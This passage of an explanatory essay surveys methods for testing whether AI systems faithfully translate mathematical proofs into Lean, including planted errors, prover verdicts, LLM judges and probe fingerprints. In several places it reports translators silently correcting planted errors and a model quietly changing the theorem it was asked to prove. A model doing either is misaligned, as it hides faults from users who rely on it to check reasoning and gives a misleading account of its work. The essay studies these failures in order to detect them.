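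The percentages leave out the unclear outputs. For number edits inside proofs, the share of outputs that received one of the other two labels ranged from 12% to 85%, depending on the system and dataset. Gemini's 4.1% on miniF2F represents 3 of 73 clear outputs, from 241 edited inputs. An output is often unclear because the whole proof is a single command such as `norm_num`, which makes Lean do the arithmetic, so the edited number never appears. Such an output hardly counts as a translation of the proof, but it doesn't show that the system restored the original number either. Even when the unclear outputs are counted, the five systems not designed for translating proofs followed a number edit inside a proof in fewer than 6% of outputs.

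The instructions may explain part of this result. Gui and colleagues gave the systems the usual instruction to write Lean code that compiles, and a false step has no proof. A translator can still keep the false step and write `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning, but Gui and colleagues did not suggest this. Cornish and colleagues, by contrast, told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes. Gui and colleagues therefore measured how the systems respond to the usual instruction, and they accept that instructions to preserve errors might improve the results.

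The labels seem reliable. The language model that assigned them also had to report which number or symbol it had found, and in 96.7% of 16,212 cases the label agreed with that report. This agreement shows only that the model was consistent, because it could have read a number from the wrong line. One of the researchers therefore compared 150 labels with the Lean code and found only two that might be wrong.

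A label of "faithful" still applies only to the edited detail, so it would not reveal an error like the wrong type in Kimina's theorem about 3^x.

### Paraphrases and random variation

Gui and colleagues also had two language models paraphrase each problem and its proof, once freely and once as numbered steps. The tester has to know that a paraphrase kept the meaning, just as a tester who alters a step has to know that the new step is invalid. Using a script, Gui and colleagues found that 96.4% of the 2,976 paraphrases kept every number and symbol, and that the rest differed only in formatting. They also read a sample of 100 and found no changes in meaning.

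An output counted as correct if Lean accepted it and a language model judged that both the statement and the proof matched the input. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was correct on 1.2% of the miniF2F problems in their original wording and on 12.7% in one paraphrased version. ProofBridge fell from 21.3% on the original wording to 17.6% on two paraphrased versions. ProofBridge was 4.1 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but behind it on all four paraphrases.

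Most of the disagreement between individual outputs comes from chance, though, because the systems choose their words partly at random and the main experiment used only one output per input. In a further experiment, Gui and colleagues drew eight outputs for each input from three of the systems. On miniF2F, two ProofBridge outputs differed in correctness 18.4% of the time when the wording was the same and 20.1% when it was different. Across the three systems and both datasets, changing the wording raised this rate by between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. Wording has a real but small effect, so a tester who compares one output from each version could easily mistake random variation for a response to the paraphrase. Feng and colleagues did not have this problem, because their models gave identical outputs to identical requests.

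### Is it unfaithful to fill a gap?

A deleted justification is harder to assess than a changed number, because the remaining text may contain nothing false. Gui and colleagues give the example of a proof that starts with (x − 3)² ≥ 0, expands this to x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, and concludes that x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1. Deleting the first two claims leaves only the conclusion, which is still true for every real x. A prover would therefore give the translated conclusion the same verdict before and after the deletion.

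Many users would want the translator to supply the missing argument, because mathematicians often leave out routine details that a formal proof needs. Gui and colleagues allow for this by deleting only reasoning that the original author wrote out, such as a calculation or the use of a theorem. However, they label an output as reverted even if it fills the gap with a single short command, and in a case this simple it is debatable whether the missing reasoning is more than a routine detail.

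The case for calling it unfaithful is stronger when the translation is used to check someone's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. If a translator supplies that justification, Lean may accept a proof that a human marker would have rejected. The accepted proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the author had proved it. As with the wrong factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1, the translator hides a fault only if the user asked for the argument to be translated, not just the claim.

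Leaving the gap open isn't always a sign of faithfulness either. Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B had the highest faithful rates for deleted justifications, but about two thirds of those outputs had no proof. Without those outputs, its rate falls from 42.6% to 12.9% on miniF2F and from 59.7% to 39.6% on MATH-500. The system probably left the gaps open because it was too weak to fill them.

A translator could also fill the gap and tell the user that it has done so. Similarly, Petrov and colleagues consider it better to correct a user's false claim openly than to fix it silently. The labels in Gui and colleagues' study can't capture this kind of help, because the labelling instructions exclude comments in the Lean code. If a translator proved the missing claim and added a comment saying that the original proof had omitted it, the output would still count as reverted.

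## Checking the output with a prover and counting failures

The argument from a failed test depends on the judge's verdicts being correct, as well as on knowing which steps are valid. Cornish and colleagues use DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean. The model often makes mistakes, but Lean checks every proof the model writes, so a bad proof does not lead to a verdict.

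### Proved, refuted or neither

Lean first compiles each translation with `sorry` in place of a proof. Code that does not compile counts as a missing output. For each translation that compiles, a program writes its negation, and the prover gets two attempts to prove each statement. The outcome is *proved* if Lean accepts a proof of the translation, *refuted* if it accepts a proof of the negation, and *inconclusive* if it accepts neither.

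For the altered step ending "so c > a", the negation looks like this:

```
theorem transitivity_negated :
  ¬ (∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), c > a) := by sorry
```

The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that", and the prover can prove this statement by supplying the numbers 3, 2 and 1.

The ¬ has to go in front of the whole statement, including the premises. If the program negated only the conclusion, the prover could never refute a step like "a > b and b > c, so a > c + 1". That step is invalid, but so is "a > b and b > c, so a ≤ c + 1", because each fails for some numbers, so the prover could prove neither. Contradictory premises would cause the opposite problem. In Kimina's theorem about a natural number x with 3^x = 5, the prover could prove both that 3^(x+2) is 51 and that it isn't. Negating the whole statement avoids both problems, because exactly one of a statement and its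 negation is true.

### Why a weak prover hides failures but does not invent them

A weak prover cannot cause false alarms, because a failure is counted only when Lean accepts a proof that refutes the original or proves the alteration. If Cornish and colleagues used a stronger prover on the same translations, some inconclusive outcomes would become verdicts and no existing verdict would change, so the number of failures could rise but not fall.

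This holds only if Lean has accepted a complete proof of the right statement. A language model may quietly change the theorem it was asked to prove, and Cornish and colleagues treat such cases as inconclusive. A proof may also contain `sorry`. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu propose four checks on the published results of Lean provers: inspecting the axioms a proof rests on, searching the proof for forbidden commands, looking for counterexamples by trying the negation, and scoring how well the formal statement matches its source. The axiom check catches `sorry` because Lean records it as an extra axiom. The matching score is meant to catch complete proofs of the wrong theorem.

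Leaving inconclusive outcomes out of the count can make an unfaithful translator look faithful. Suppose a translator answers every input with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean code compiles, but nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so every outcome is inconclusive and the failure rate is zero. A milder form of this problem could affect real comparisons. If one system writes Lean code that is awkward to reason about, the prover will settle fewer of its translations, and the system will look more faithful than one that makes the same mistakes in simpler code. A low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of inconclusive outcomes.

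### How language models do as judges

A language model asked whether a translation is faithful will nearly always give an answer, but nothing checks that answer. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often such judges are wrong about English sentences translated into first-order logic. They took correct formulas and changed one detail in each, such as swapping "all" and "some", adding or removing a "not", or reversing an "if … then". They used the solver Z3 to confirm that the changes altered the formulas' meaning. A good judge accepts the original formula and rejects the changed one. Because the edit is in the translation and not in the input, the experiment tests the judge rather than the translator.

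The sentences came from three collections. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA contain short statements of facts and rules. Clark and Katz wrote LongFaithCheck to be harder, with 7 to 10 properties or relations in each item. Each cell gives the percentage of correct formulas that the judge accepted, then the percentage of changed formulas that it rejected.

| Judge | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
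|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100.0 / 53.9 | 98.8 / 41.9 | 98.9 / 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.7 / 41.9 | 83.1 / 60.5 | 100.0 / 5.0 |
| Majority of the three | 99.4 / 61.1 | 97.1 / 64.9 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| FOL-Proof | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The language models made both kinds of mistake. Mistral accepted 95% of the changed formulas in LongFaithCheck, so a tester relying on it would miss almost every fault of this kind. Qwen rejected about 20% of the correct formulas in ProofWriter, so a tester relying on it would count failures that never happened. A failure count from such a judge can be too high or too low, so it is not a lower bound. Taking a majority vote did not help much, and Qwen alone had a better average of the two percentages than the vote on all three collections.

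These judges are small models from 2024, which Clark and Katz chose partly because they were cheap to run. Larger models would probably do better, so the percentages aren't estimates of their performance. But a better model would still need the same kind of testing to show which way its errors lean.

The results were worse on translations that language models had produced. Of 3,000 such translations of LongFaithCheck sentences, 692 matched the reference formulas. Qwen accepted 51.6% of those and rejected 39.0% of the others, which is worse than chance. A rule that accepted every well-formed formula and rejected the rest did better than any of the methods that used a language model, because 1,288 of the 3,000 translations were not well-formed.

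Some of those methods translate a formula into English and then back into logic, and check whether the two formulas agree. On PrOntoQA, this procedure accepted 94.2% of correct formulas but rejected only 16.0% of changed ones. The weakness is that the procedure starts from the formula and doesn't use the original sentence, so a wrong formula passes if the second formula agrees with it.

### A judge that consults a grammar

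FOL-Proof, the system in the table's last row, reaches its verdict without a language model. It parses the sentence with a hand-written grammar of English and produces the readings the grammar allows. For "Every student read a book", these include one where each student may have read a different book and one where they all read the same book. A program turns each reading it can into a formula, and Z3 checks whether the translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. If so, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a well-formed translation only if the search was complete and no formula matched, and it abstains if the search was incomplete or Z3 ran out of time.

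Like an inconclusive outcome in Lean, abstaining here keeps a lack of computing time from being counted as a fault in the translation. It can also leave many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to filter translations before a program answered logic questions from them, and required a certificate for every premise and for the question itself. Every answer the program gave was correct, but it could answer only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in a third collection, RuleTaker.

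The perfect scores also depend on the material. FOL-Proof handles a restricted range of English and needs conventions for writing names and rules in each collection. Clark and Katz prepared these conventions with a language model's help and tested them on cases from the benchmarks. FOL-Proof abstained on 22.2% of ProofWriter's correct reference formulas. Its logic has no equality sign and no functions such as addition, so it could not express "3^(x+2) = 45" or most other mathematical steps in this field.

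On translations written by language models, FOL-Proof accepted 52 that differed from the reference formulas, 10 in LongFaithCheck and 42 in PrOntoQA. Clark and Katz note that its accuracy would be 100% on both if these counted as genuine ambiguity. That seems fair for five of them, which have the form "Some A saw every B". This can mean that one A saw all the Bs or that each B was seen by some A. Counting the other 47 as ambiguity is harder to justify. In these, FOL-Proof accepted "not every A is B" as a translation of "As are not B", and "no A is P" for "Some A is not P". The grammar allows these readings, but Clark and Katz acknowledge that speakers would not ordinarily intend them, so a user who wanted the ordinary meaning would have received a wrong translation with a certificate.

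### From verdicts to a lower bound

The test can detect error induction, silent correction and missing outputs. No output can fall under more than one of these, so the tester can add them up. Let N be the number of pairs, R the number of originals refuted, P the number of altered steps proved, and M the number of missing outputs among all 2N inputs. The share of outputs known to be unfaithful is

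L = (R + P + M) / 2N = ½ · R/N + ½ · P/N + M/2N

In words, it is half the share of originals refuted, plus half the share of altered steps proved, plus the share of all inputs with no output. The first two shares are halved because originals and altered steps each make up half of the inputs.

A test with 1,000 pairs has 2,000 inputs. If the prover refutes 30 originals and proves 250 altered steps, and 100 outputs are missing, then L = (30 + 250 + 100)/2,000 = 19%. The true rate of unfaithfulness is at least 19%, because semantic drift and translations the prover could not settle can only add to it.

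The number of inconclusive outcomes limits how much a better prover could change the count. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 outputs are inconclusive. If all 200 had the wrong truth value, the total would rise from 380 to 580, or 29%. A perfect prover would therefore give a figure between 19% and 29%. The rate of unfaithfulness could still be higher than 29%, because this range leaves out semantic drift.

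The 19% failure rate also depends on testing equal numbers of valid and invalid steps. If 95% of the steps were valid, the same translator would have a failure rate of about 9% (0.95 × 3% for refuted originals, plus 0.05 × 25% for proved errors, plus 5% for missing outputs). But a quarter of the invalid steps would still be proved after translation, and that matters more than either total to someone using Lean to find mistakes.

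### Correcting for mislabelled inputs

The bound assumes that every original is valid and every altered step is invalid. Suppose instead that a share α of the originals is really invalid and a share β of the altered steps is really valid. At worst, every mislabelled step produces a false failure, so the R refuted originals include at most αN of them and the P proved alterations at most βN. Subtracting both leaves at least R + P + M − (α + β)N unfaithful outputs. Dividing by 2N gives

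L − (α + β)/2

The three language models that checked the edits rejected 2.2% of them on average. If the edits they accepted left the steps valid, and all the original steps are valid, the correction is at most 1.1 percentage points, which would lower the 19% in the example to 17.9%. A few of the original steps may also be invalid. The manual check of 210 statements was compatible with up to about 1.4% of steps lacking a premise they need. Including these raises the largest correction to 1.8 points and lowers the example's figure to 17.2%.

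This is a worst case. Some mislabelled inputs will produce missing or inconclusive outputs, which don't affect the two counts. Others will hide a fault, for example when a translator repairs an invalid original and the prover's verdict looks right. The 2.2% is also an average over four datasets, and the checkers rejected more edits in the harder ones, so a score on a harder dataset needs its own correction.

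Benchmarks that rely on reference answers can have much larger labelling problems. *Ground False*, a study of errors in formal mathematics benchmarks, examined six collections besides the one it corrected and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of their reference formalisations were unfaithful. A translator that disagreed with an unfaithful reference might well be right.

### Should a missing output count as a failure?

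Cornish and colleagues have a practical reason to count missing outputs as unfaithful. Otherwise, a translator could improve its score by producing no output for difficult inputs.

For someone checking an argument, though, a missing output is far less harmful than a silent correction. If nothing comes back or Lean rejects the code, the user can see the failure and try again or ask a person, whereas a silent correction looks like a success. The total L gives both the same weight, so a system that often fails visibly can get the same score as one that often makes silent corrections.

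Some missing outputs may not have been caused by the translator. Cornish and colleagues recorded an output as missing when their program could not find the theorem's parts in the model's answer. They also recorded one as missing, without running the model, when the prompt was longer than 4,000 characters. Herald's output was limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 16,384 for the other three specialised systems, although its Lean statements were usually well below 2,048 tokens.

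The simplest solution is to report the parts separately. In the example, 14 of the 19 percentage points come from wrong truth values and 5 from missing outputs. Leaving out the missing outputs gives 280 failures among 1,900 translations, or 14.7%. Cornish and colleagues publish the three parts next to the total, so readers can apply their own weights.

### What the eight systems did

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised autoformalisers with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald) and four much larger general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus).

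Among the specialised systems, Goedel had the best overall score, followed by StepFun. Kimina and Herald scored noticeably lower. Goedel had the lowest rate of error induction and was the only one with fewer than 10% of outputs missing on the three harder datasets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. But it had the highest rate of silent correction, especially on those three. On GSM8K, all four specialised systems often turned invalid steps into provable statements.

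All four general-purpose models silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised systems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores and beat Goedel on every dataset, mainly because they preserved more errors. Of the general-purpose models, Claude had the most originals proved, and Gemini had the most altered steps refuted.

Each rate is based on at least 1,282 steps, from which Cornish and colleagues derive a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points. The real margin is probably somewhat larger, because each solution supplied about eleven steps on average and steps from the same solution resemble each other. Small differences between systems therefore warrant some caution.

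The separate rates do not show what happened to the two halves of a pair. For that, Cornish and colleagues also sorted the pairs by both verdicts:

| | Altered step refuted | Altered step proved |
|---|---|---|
| **Original proved** | Both verdicts as expected | The error has disappeared |
| **Original refuted** | Both outputs false | Both verdicts wrong |

Any pair with a missing or inconclusive output goes into a fifth group, the unsettled pairs. Few pairs had a refuted original for any system, so nearly all the settled pairs are in the table's top row. Of the specialised systems, Goedel had the fewest unsettled pairs and the most pairs with both verdicts as expected. On the three harder datasets, it also had the most pairs in which the error had disappeared.

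### What changed with rule-based edits

Cornish and colleagues ran the four specialised systems again on the steps that their rule-based program had altered. The original steps were the same, so only the results for altered steps could change. The table shows the change in percentage points when rule-based edits replaced the model-written ones, first in the share refuted and then in the share proved.

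| System | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | −2.4 / +2.0 | −10.5 / +10.8 | −10.4 / +10.8 | −8.6 / +8.8 |
| StepFun | −5.9 / +2.0 | −2.8 / +5.0 | −4.6 / +3.3 | −4.1 / +3.6 |
| Kimina | +2.8 / +1.7 | +1.5 / +0.8 | −0.7 / +1.3 | +0.7 / +0.3 |
| Herald | +2.8 / −1.8 | −0.2 / +1.6 | +1.3 / +1.6 | +1.6 / +1.1 |

The share for each outcome changed by an average of 2.5 points across all systems and datasets, and the ranking of the four systems did not change on any dataset. The share of missing outputs changed by only 1.1 points on average. So the way the edits were made had little effect on whether the systems could write valid Lean.

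Goedel is the exception. On the three harder datasets, about 9 to 11 points moved from refuted to proved, while its missing and inconclusive shares changed by at most 0.3 points. Half of that movement enters the overall score, so Goedel became about 4 to 5 points worse on those datasets, while StepFun became about 2 points worse. If the unchanged ranking refers to the overall score, Goedel must have started roughly 3 points or more ahead of StepFun on each of the three, because the change of edits would have erased a smaller lead.

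Cornish and colleagues suggest that rule-based errors are cruder, so a strong model notices and fixes them more easily. Alternatively, some rule-based edits may have left the step valid, as the one that produced "13 is odd" did. The system best at translating valid steps would then show the largest rise in provable outputs. The audits covered only model-written edits, so they do not rule this out.

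By a rough calculation, ineffective edits are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Suppose Goedel's outputs were provable for 80% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones. Each extra 1% of ineffective edits would then raise its proved share by 0.6 points, so a rise of 10.8 points would require 18% of the edits to be ineffective. The other systems received the same edits, so Kimina's proved share should also have risen clearly, unless its outputs were nearly as provable for invalid steps as for valid ones. It rose by at most 1.3 points on the harder datasets. Ineffective edits may account for part of Goedel's change, but the pattern fits better with Goedel correcting crude errors more often.

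### Do better formalisers correct more errors?

From the results for the specialised systems, Cornish and colleagues conclude that developers face a tension in training autoformalisers, because the systems that best preserve valid steps are also the most likely to correct invalid ones. They suspect that training a model to produce provable Lean code teaches it to repair whatever it receives. Goedel fits this description, but the comparison is flawed because a system can only correct an error silently if the prover can settle its output, and Goedel produced such outputs more often than the other three.

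Two invented translators show how much this can matter. The counts are for 1,000 altered steps.

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 50 | 400 |
| Inconclusive | 50 | 100 |
| Refuted | 630 | 350 |
| Proved | 270 | 150 |
| Proved, as a share of all steps | 27% | 15% |
| Proved, as a share of settled steps | 30% | 30% |

By the measure that Cornish and colleagues use, A corrects almost twice as many errors as B. But when the prover can settle their output, the two translators are equally likely to have corrected the error. A's count is higher because it is better at writing usable Lean. The share of settled steps in which the error was corrected is a fairer way to compare how prone systems are to correcting errors, though it is still imperfect because the steps that B manages to translate are probably the easier ones.

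The sorted pairs suggest that something like this is happening. As the datasets get harder, Goedel's share of pairs with both verdicts as expected and its share in which the error disappeared tend to fall together. If correcting errors came at the expense of preserving them, one share should rise as the other falls. A joint decline fits better with harder mathematics mostly producing more unsettled pairs. It also makes a special tendency to correct errors a less likely explanation for Goedel's high share of lost errors, which may reflect its having fewer unsettled pairs than the other models. It doesn't rule out such a tendency, which the results with rule-based edits give some reason to suspect.

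There are also only four specialised systems. If skill with valid steps were unrelated to silent correction, the best of four systems on one measure would still be the worst on the other a quarter of the time. Repeating the pattern on several datasets adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same four systems produced it each time.

The general-purpose models are better evidence, and they count against a general rule that better translators correct more. They silently corrected errors less often than the specialised systems, even though they mostly had fewer missing outputs and so had more opportunities to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both valid and invalid steps, so a system can preserve valid reasoning without repairing invalid reasoning, at least at the size of those models.

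The cause of the difference is less clear. The general-purpose models are much larger, and their developers did not train them specifically for autoformalisation. The instruction not to correct mistakes may also have helped, especially as its worked examples included the false sum "5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365" copied into Lean unchanged. But the examples may also have increased error induction, because in all three the Lean statement leaves out the context that came with the step. A model that followed them closely would do no harm in plain arithmetic, but it would turn a step that needs its premises into an invalid one.

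Running the general-purpose models without the instruction would show how much of their advantage comes from it. For the specialised systems, Cornish and colleagues propose adding invalid inputs to the training data so that the systems learn to preserve errors. If Goedel then lost fewer errors and kept its low rate of error induction, the tension would come from the training data rather than from translating well.

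## When passed tests can support faithfulness

Before treating a passed test as evidence of faithfulness, the tester needs to know how likely a wrong translation was to fail.

*Probes* are additional statements that help tell a faithful translation from an unfaithful one. For example, if a translator has turned the formula x³ + 2x into computer code, "At x = 5, the value is 135" is a probe. Code that gives another value at x = 5 is wrong, but code that gives 135 may still be wrong for other values of x.

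Passed tests support faithfulness only if a randomly chosen probe has at least probability α of exposing any given wrong translation the system might produce. For simple formulas, a tester can prove this. For example, two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at no more than three values of x. If the correct formula and the code's formula are both polynomials of this kind, and the tester picks x at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, then α is at least 0.997. A single passed probe is then strong evidence that the translation is faithful, without any reference code.

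For other mistakes, α is zero. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, check Lean versions of formulas from the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, partly by computing both sides at sampled points. They warn that sampling can miss a statement that fails to exclude isolated points. For example, "x/x = 1 for every real x" is false in Lean, where 0/0 is 0, but a tester who samples real numbers at random will almost never pick 0.

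### How many probes a tester needs

If a probe exposes a wrong translation with probability at least α, it misses with probability at most 1 − α. The chance that k independent probes all miss is therefore at most (1 − α)^k. Since 1 − α is never more than e^(−α), this chance is also at most e^(−αk). To keep it below some small number δ, it is enough to have

k ≥ ln(1/δ)/α

With α = 0.31 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 4.61/0.31 = 14.9, so the tester needs 15 probes. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, because 0.69^k already falls below 1% at k = 13.

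The 1% is the chance that a wrong translation passes. The chance that a passing translation is wrong also depends on what share of the translator's outputs are wrong. Suppose faithful translations always pass. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong, about 0.25% of those that pass will be wrong. If nine tenths are wrong, the figure is about 8%.

α is also a minimum over all possible mistakes, and using an average instead can be badly misleading. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, where language models made repeated attempts at 128 competition problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − α)^k predicts. The average across problems fell far more slowly, because the models almost never succeeded on a few of them.

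The effect on the number of probes needed can be large. Suppose the exposure rates of different mistakes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.62. Fifteen probes would then miss about 10% of the wrong translations, compared with 0.4% if every mistake had the average rate of 0.31, and getting down to 1% would take 161 probes. Mistakes with very low rates are also the hardest to measure. If one probe in 1,000 exposes a mistake, a tester who tries 100 probes will usually find nothing, just as they would if no probe could expose it.

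To estimate α at all, the tester needs some translations that are known to be wrong, and the estimate covers only mistakes like those.

### Fingerprints made of consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh apply this reasoning to Lean in the workshop paper *The Faithfulness Gap*. They start from the idea that a statement's meaning lies in what it implies and what implies it. For "every multiple of 4 is even", one probe might be the consequence "every multiple of 8 is even", and another might be the stronger claim "every multiple of 2 is even".

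A language model writes the probes in ordinary language and predicts how each relates to the original statement. An autoformaliser translates the probes into Lean, and a prover spends up to 30 seconds on each query. For a candidate translation F, with T again standing for Lean and its library, the results form a *fingerprint* with two parts:

- Φ⁺, the probes P for which T ⊢ F → P
- Φ⁻, the probes P for which T ⊢ P → F

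Both directions matter because the first part alone would not reveal an addition. If F contains everything in the original and something more, it still implies all the original's consequences.

A program makes perturbed twins of the original statement to aim the probes at likely mistakes. It may swap "for every" with "there is", drop a premise, change the conclusion or change a type. The language model then writes probes that follow from the original but not from the twin. The twin is used only to choose the probes, and the translator never sees it. Mohammad and Sheikh make the twins by rule because language models often wrote nonsense or introduced several mistakes at once when making them. They report that 12 probes made this way detect as many faults as 32 general ones.

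The final score is the weighted share of probes on which F behaves as predicted. Translations that score at least 0.93 are accepted, those below 0.78 are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

### A provable statement with the wrong meaning

Mohammad and Sheikh's main example is the extreme value theorem, "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. They compare three Lean versions. The first, `evt_A`, assumes that the set K is compact and not empty and that f is continuous on it. The third, `evt_C`, has the same premises but reverses the order of the quantifiers in the conclusion:

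```
evt_A:  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
evt_C:  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The first line requires a single point x whose value is at least as high as every other point's, so the function attains its maximum at x. The second requires only that for each point y there is some point x whose value is at least as high. This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. So `evt_C` is provable but doesn't establish that a maximum exists.

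The second version, `evt_B`, leaves out the premise that K is not empty. This makes the version false, because an empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur. Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless state on their project page that a prover can prove all three. It is less obvious whether `evt_B` is unfaithful, because the English sentence doesn't mention non-emptiness either, so a literal translation would omit it.

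`evt_C` is the harder problem because a perfect prover would give it the same fingerprint as `evt_A`. If F is provable, then every probe implies F, since F holds whatever else is true, and F implies exactly those probes that are provable without it. Neither fact depends on what F is about, so all provable statements have the same fingerprint. All refutable statements share a different fingerprint, because they imply every probe and only refutable probes imply them. So for statements that can be proved or refuted, a perfect prover's fingerprints contain no more information than truth values.

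Mohammad and Sheikh's ε-faithfulness has the same weakness, because it depends on provable equivalence. Lean can prove both `evt_A` and `evt_C`, so it can also prove that they are equivalent, and `evt_C` counts as faithful.

Two statements can be proved to imply each other in Lean even when they mean different things. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two unrelated facts, that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. Each "implies" the other because Lean's library contains proofs of both. To measure how often this happens, the paper gave GPT-5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements with different meanings and asked it to prove the implications. Two of the prompts asked only for proofs that compile, and the model proved both directions for 43 pairs under one and 45 under the other. A stronger prover would find such proofs for more pairs.

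So fingerprints can separate `evt_A` from `evt_C` only when the prover misses a proof that exists. If a prover can derive a probe from `evt_A` in 30 seconds but not from `evt_C`, the probe is probably closer in meaning to `evt_A`, but this is a rule of thumb that depends on how weak the prover is. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of the method's remaining errors, but for statements like `evt_C`, a stronger prover would remove the difference that the method relies on.

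The paper's results suggest that such statements are common. One of its simpler tests flags a translation if the prover cannot prove it. This test flagged 3% of the faithful translations and 41.2% of the unfaithful ones, so the prover apparently proved 97% of the faithful translations and almost 59% of the unfaithful ones.

Other researchers avoid the problem by restricting what counts as a proof of equivalence. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) limits one of its search commands to the other statement, so that the command cannot find the answer in the library. *AIProver* (2026) first checks whether either statement can be proved on its own. If so, it counts both directions as failed, with one exception. Li and colleagues permit only certain steps, such as rearranging a formula or rewriting it with an equation from the library, and a program checks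 that the proof depends on the other statement. Their method accepted none of the 104 mismatched pairs and up to 330 of 407 equivalent ones.

A probe test could apply the same rule and count "F implies P" only if the proof uses F. But all three methods compare a translation with a trusted reference, so their results don't show how well the rule would work with probes.

### What the guarantees assume

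Mohammad and Sheikh first argue that F is equivalent to the original statement N if the two have the same fingerprint over a suitable set of probes. Their proof treats N as one of the probes. N implies itself, so N is in its own fingerprint. If F has the same fingerprint, then F must also imply N. The same argument in the other direction shows that N implies F.

This works only if the probes include the correct formal version of N or an equivalent of it. The paper concludes that they do from the condition that the set of probes is closed under equivalence, meaning that it contains every statement equivalent to any of its members. But a closed set can still leave out the correct version and all its equivalents. The correct version is also the reference answer that the method is supposed to do without. A tester who had it could check the two implications directly, without any other probes.

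The first of the paper's two main theorems is the calculation with α, applied to one wrong translation at a time. The second covers everything a translator produces. Suppose that a probe exposes each wrong translation with probability at least α₀, and let

k ≥ ln(1/(δε))/α₀

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a tester using a single set of k probes misjudges at most a share ε of the translator's outputs. Each wrong translation passes every probe with probability at most δε, so the average share of outputs that are wrong but pass is at most δε. If that share exceeded ε with probability greater than δ, its average would exceed δε. With α₀ = 0.31 and both δ and ε at 1%, 30 probes are enough.

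Both theorems take the exposure rate α as given, and the first also assumes that the prover settles every probe it should. These conditions contradict each other for `evt_C`, because a prover that finds every proof gives `evt_C` the same fingerprint as `evt_A`. No correctly labelled probe can then expose `evt_C`, so α is zero.

### What timeouts do to the guarantee

Mohammad and Sheikh consider provers that run out of time. They define η as the probability that the prover fails to settle a probe it should have settled, and add kη to the chance of missing a mistake. This lowers the guaranteed detection rate from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − kη.

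They estimate η at 0.07 for a limit of 30 seconds and use 32 probes. Then kη is 2.24, and the formula's lower bound on the probability of detection is −1.24 − δ, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Even the 15 probes needed for α = 0.31 are too many, because 15 × 0.07 = 1.05, which exceeds 1. Adding probes eventually makes the bound worse. For α = 0.31, the bound is tightest at about five probes, where it guarantees a detection rate of only 49%.

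The bound is this weak because it treats one timeout as spoiling the whole test, even though any of the other probes might still expose the mistake. If timeouts are independent of each other and of which probes expose the mistake, each probe gets an answer and exposes the mistake with probability α(1 − η) = 0.31 × 0.93 = 0.288. The number of probes needed for δ = 1% then rises only from 15 to 16, and 32 probes miss about 2 mistakes in 100,000.

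But timeouts are unlikely to be independent, because every query about a translation contains the same F. If F involves an awkward definition, the prover may time out on all 32 queries. In the worst case, 7% of translations would time out on every probe and the rest on none. The average timeout rate would still be η = 0.07, but at least 7% of wrong translations would go undetected, however many probes the tester used.

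The probes may not be independent of each other either. One language model writes them all for the same statement, so several may test nearly the same thing.

An autoformaliser also translates the probes, so they can contain the same mistake as the translation being tested. An autoformaliser that writes "prime" for "odd" turns both "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and the probe "there is an odd number greater than 100" into statements about primes. The first still implies the second, so the probe passes.

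### Groups, monoids and an "undetectable" mistake

Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that their method can't detect what they call convention drift, where a translation follows a different convention but every probe gives the same result. Their example is the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, in which every element has an inverse. A homomorphism is a map between groups that respects the operation. Its kernel is trivial if the map sends only the identity element to the identity, and the map is injective if it sends no two elements to the same element.

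The candidate translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and the method classified it as faithful. Mohammad and Sheikh explain that the theorem uses no property of groups that monoids lack, so the difference is only a matter of convention.

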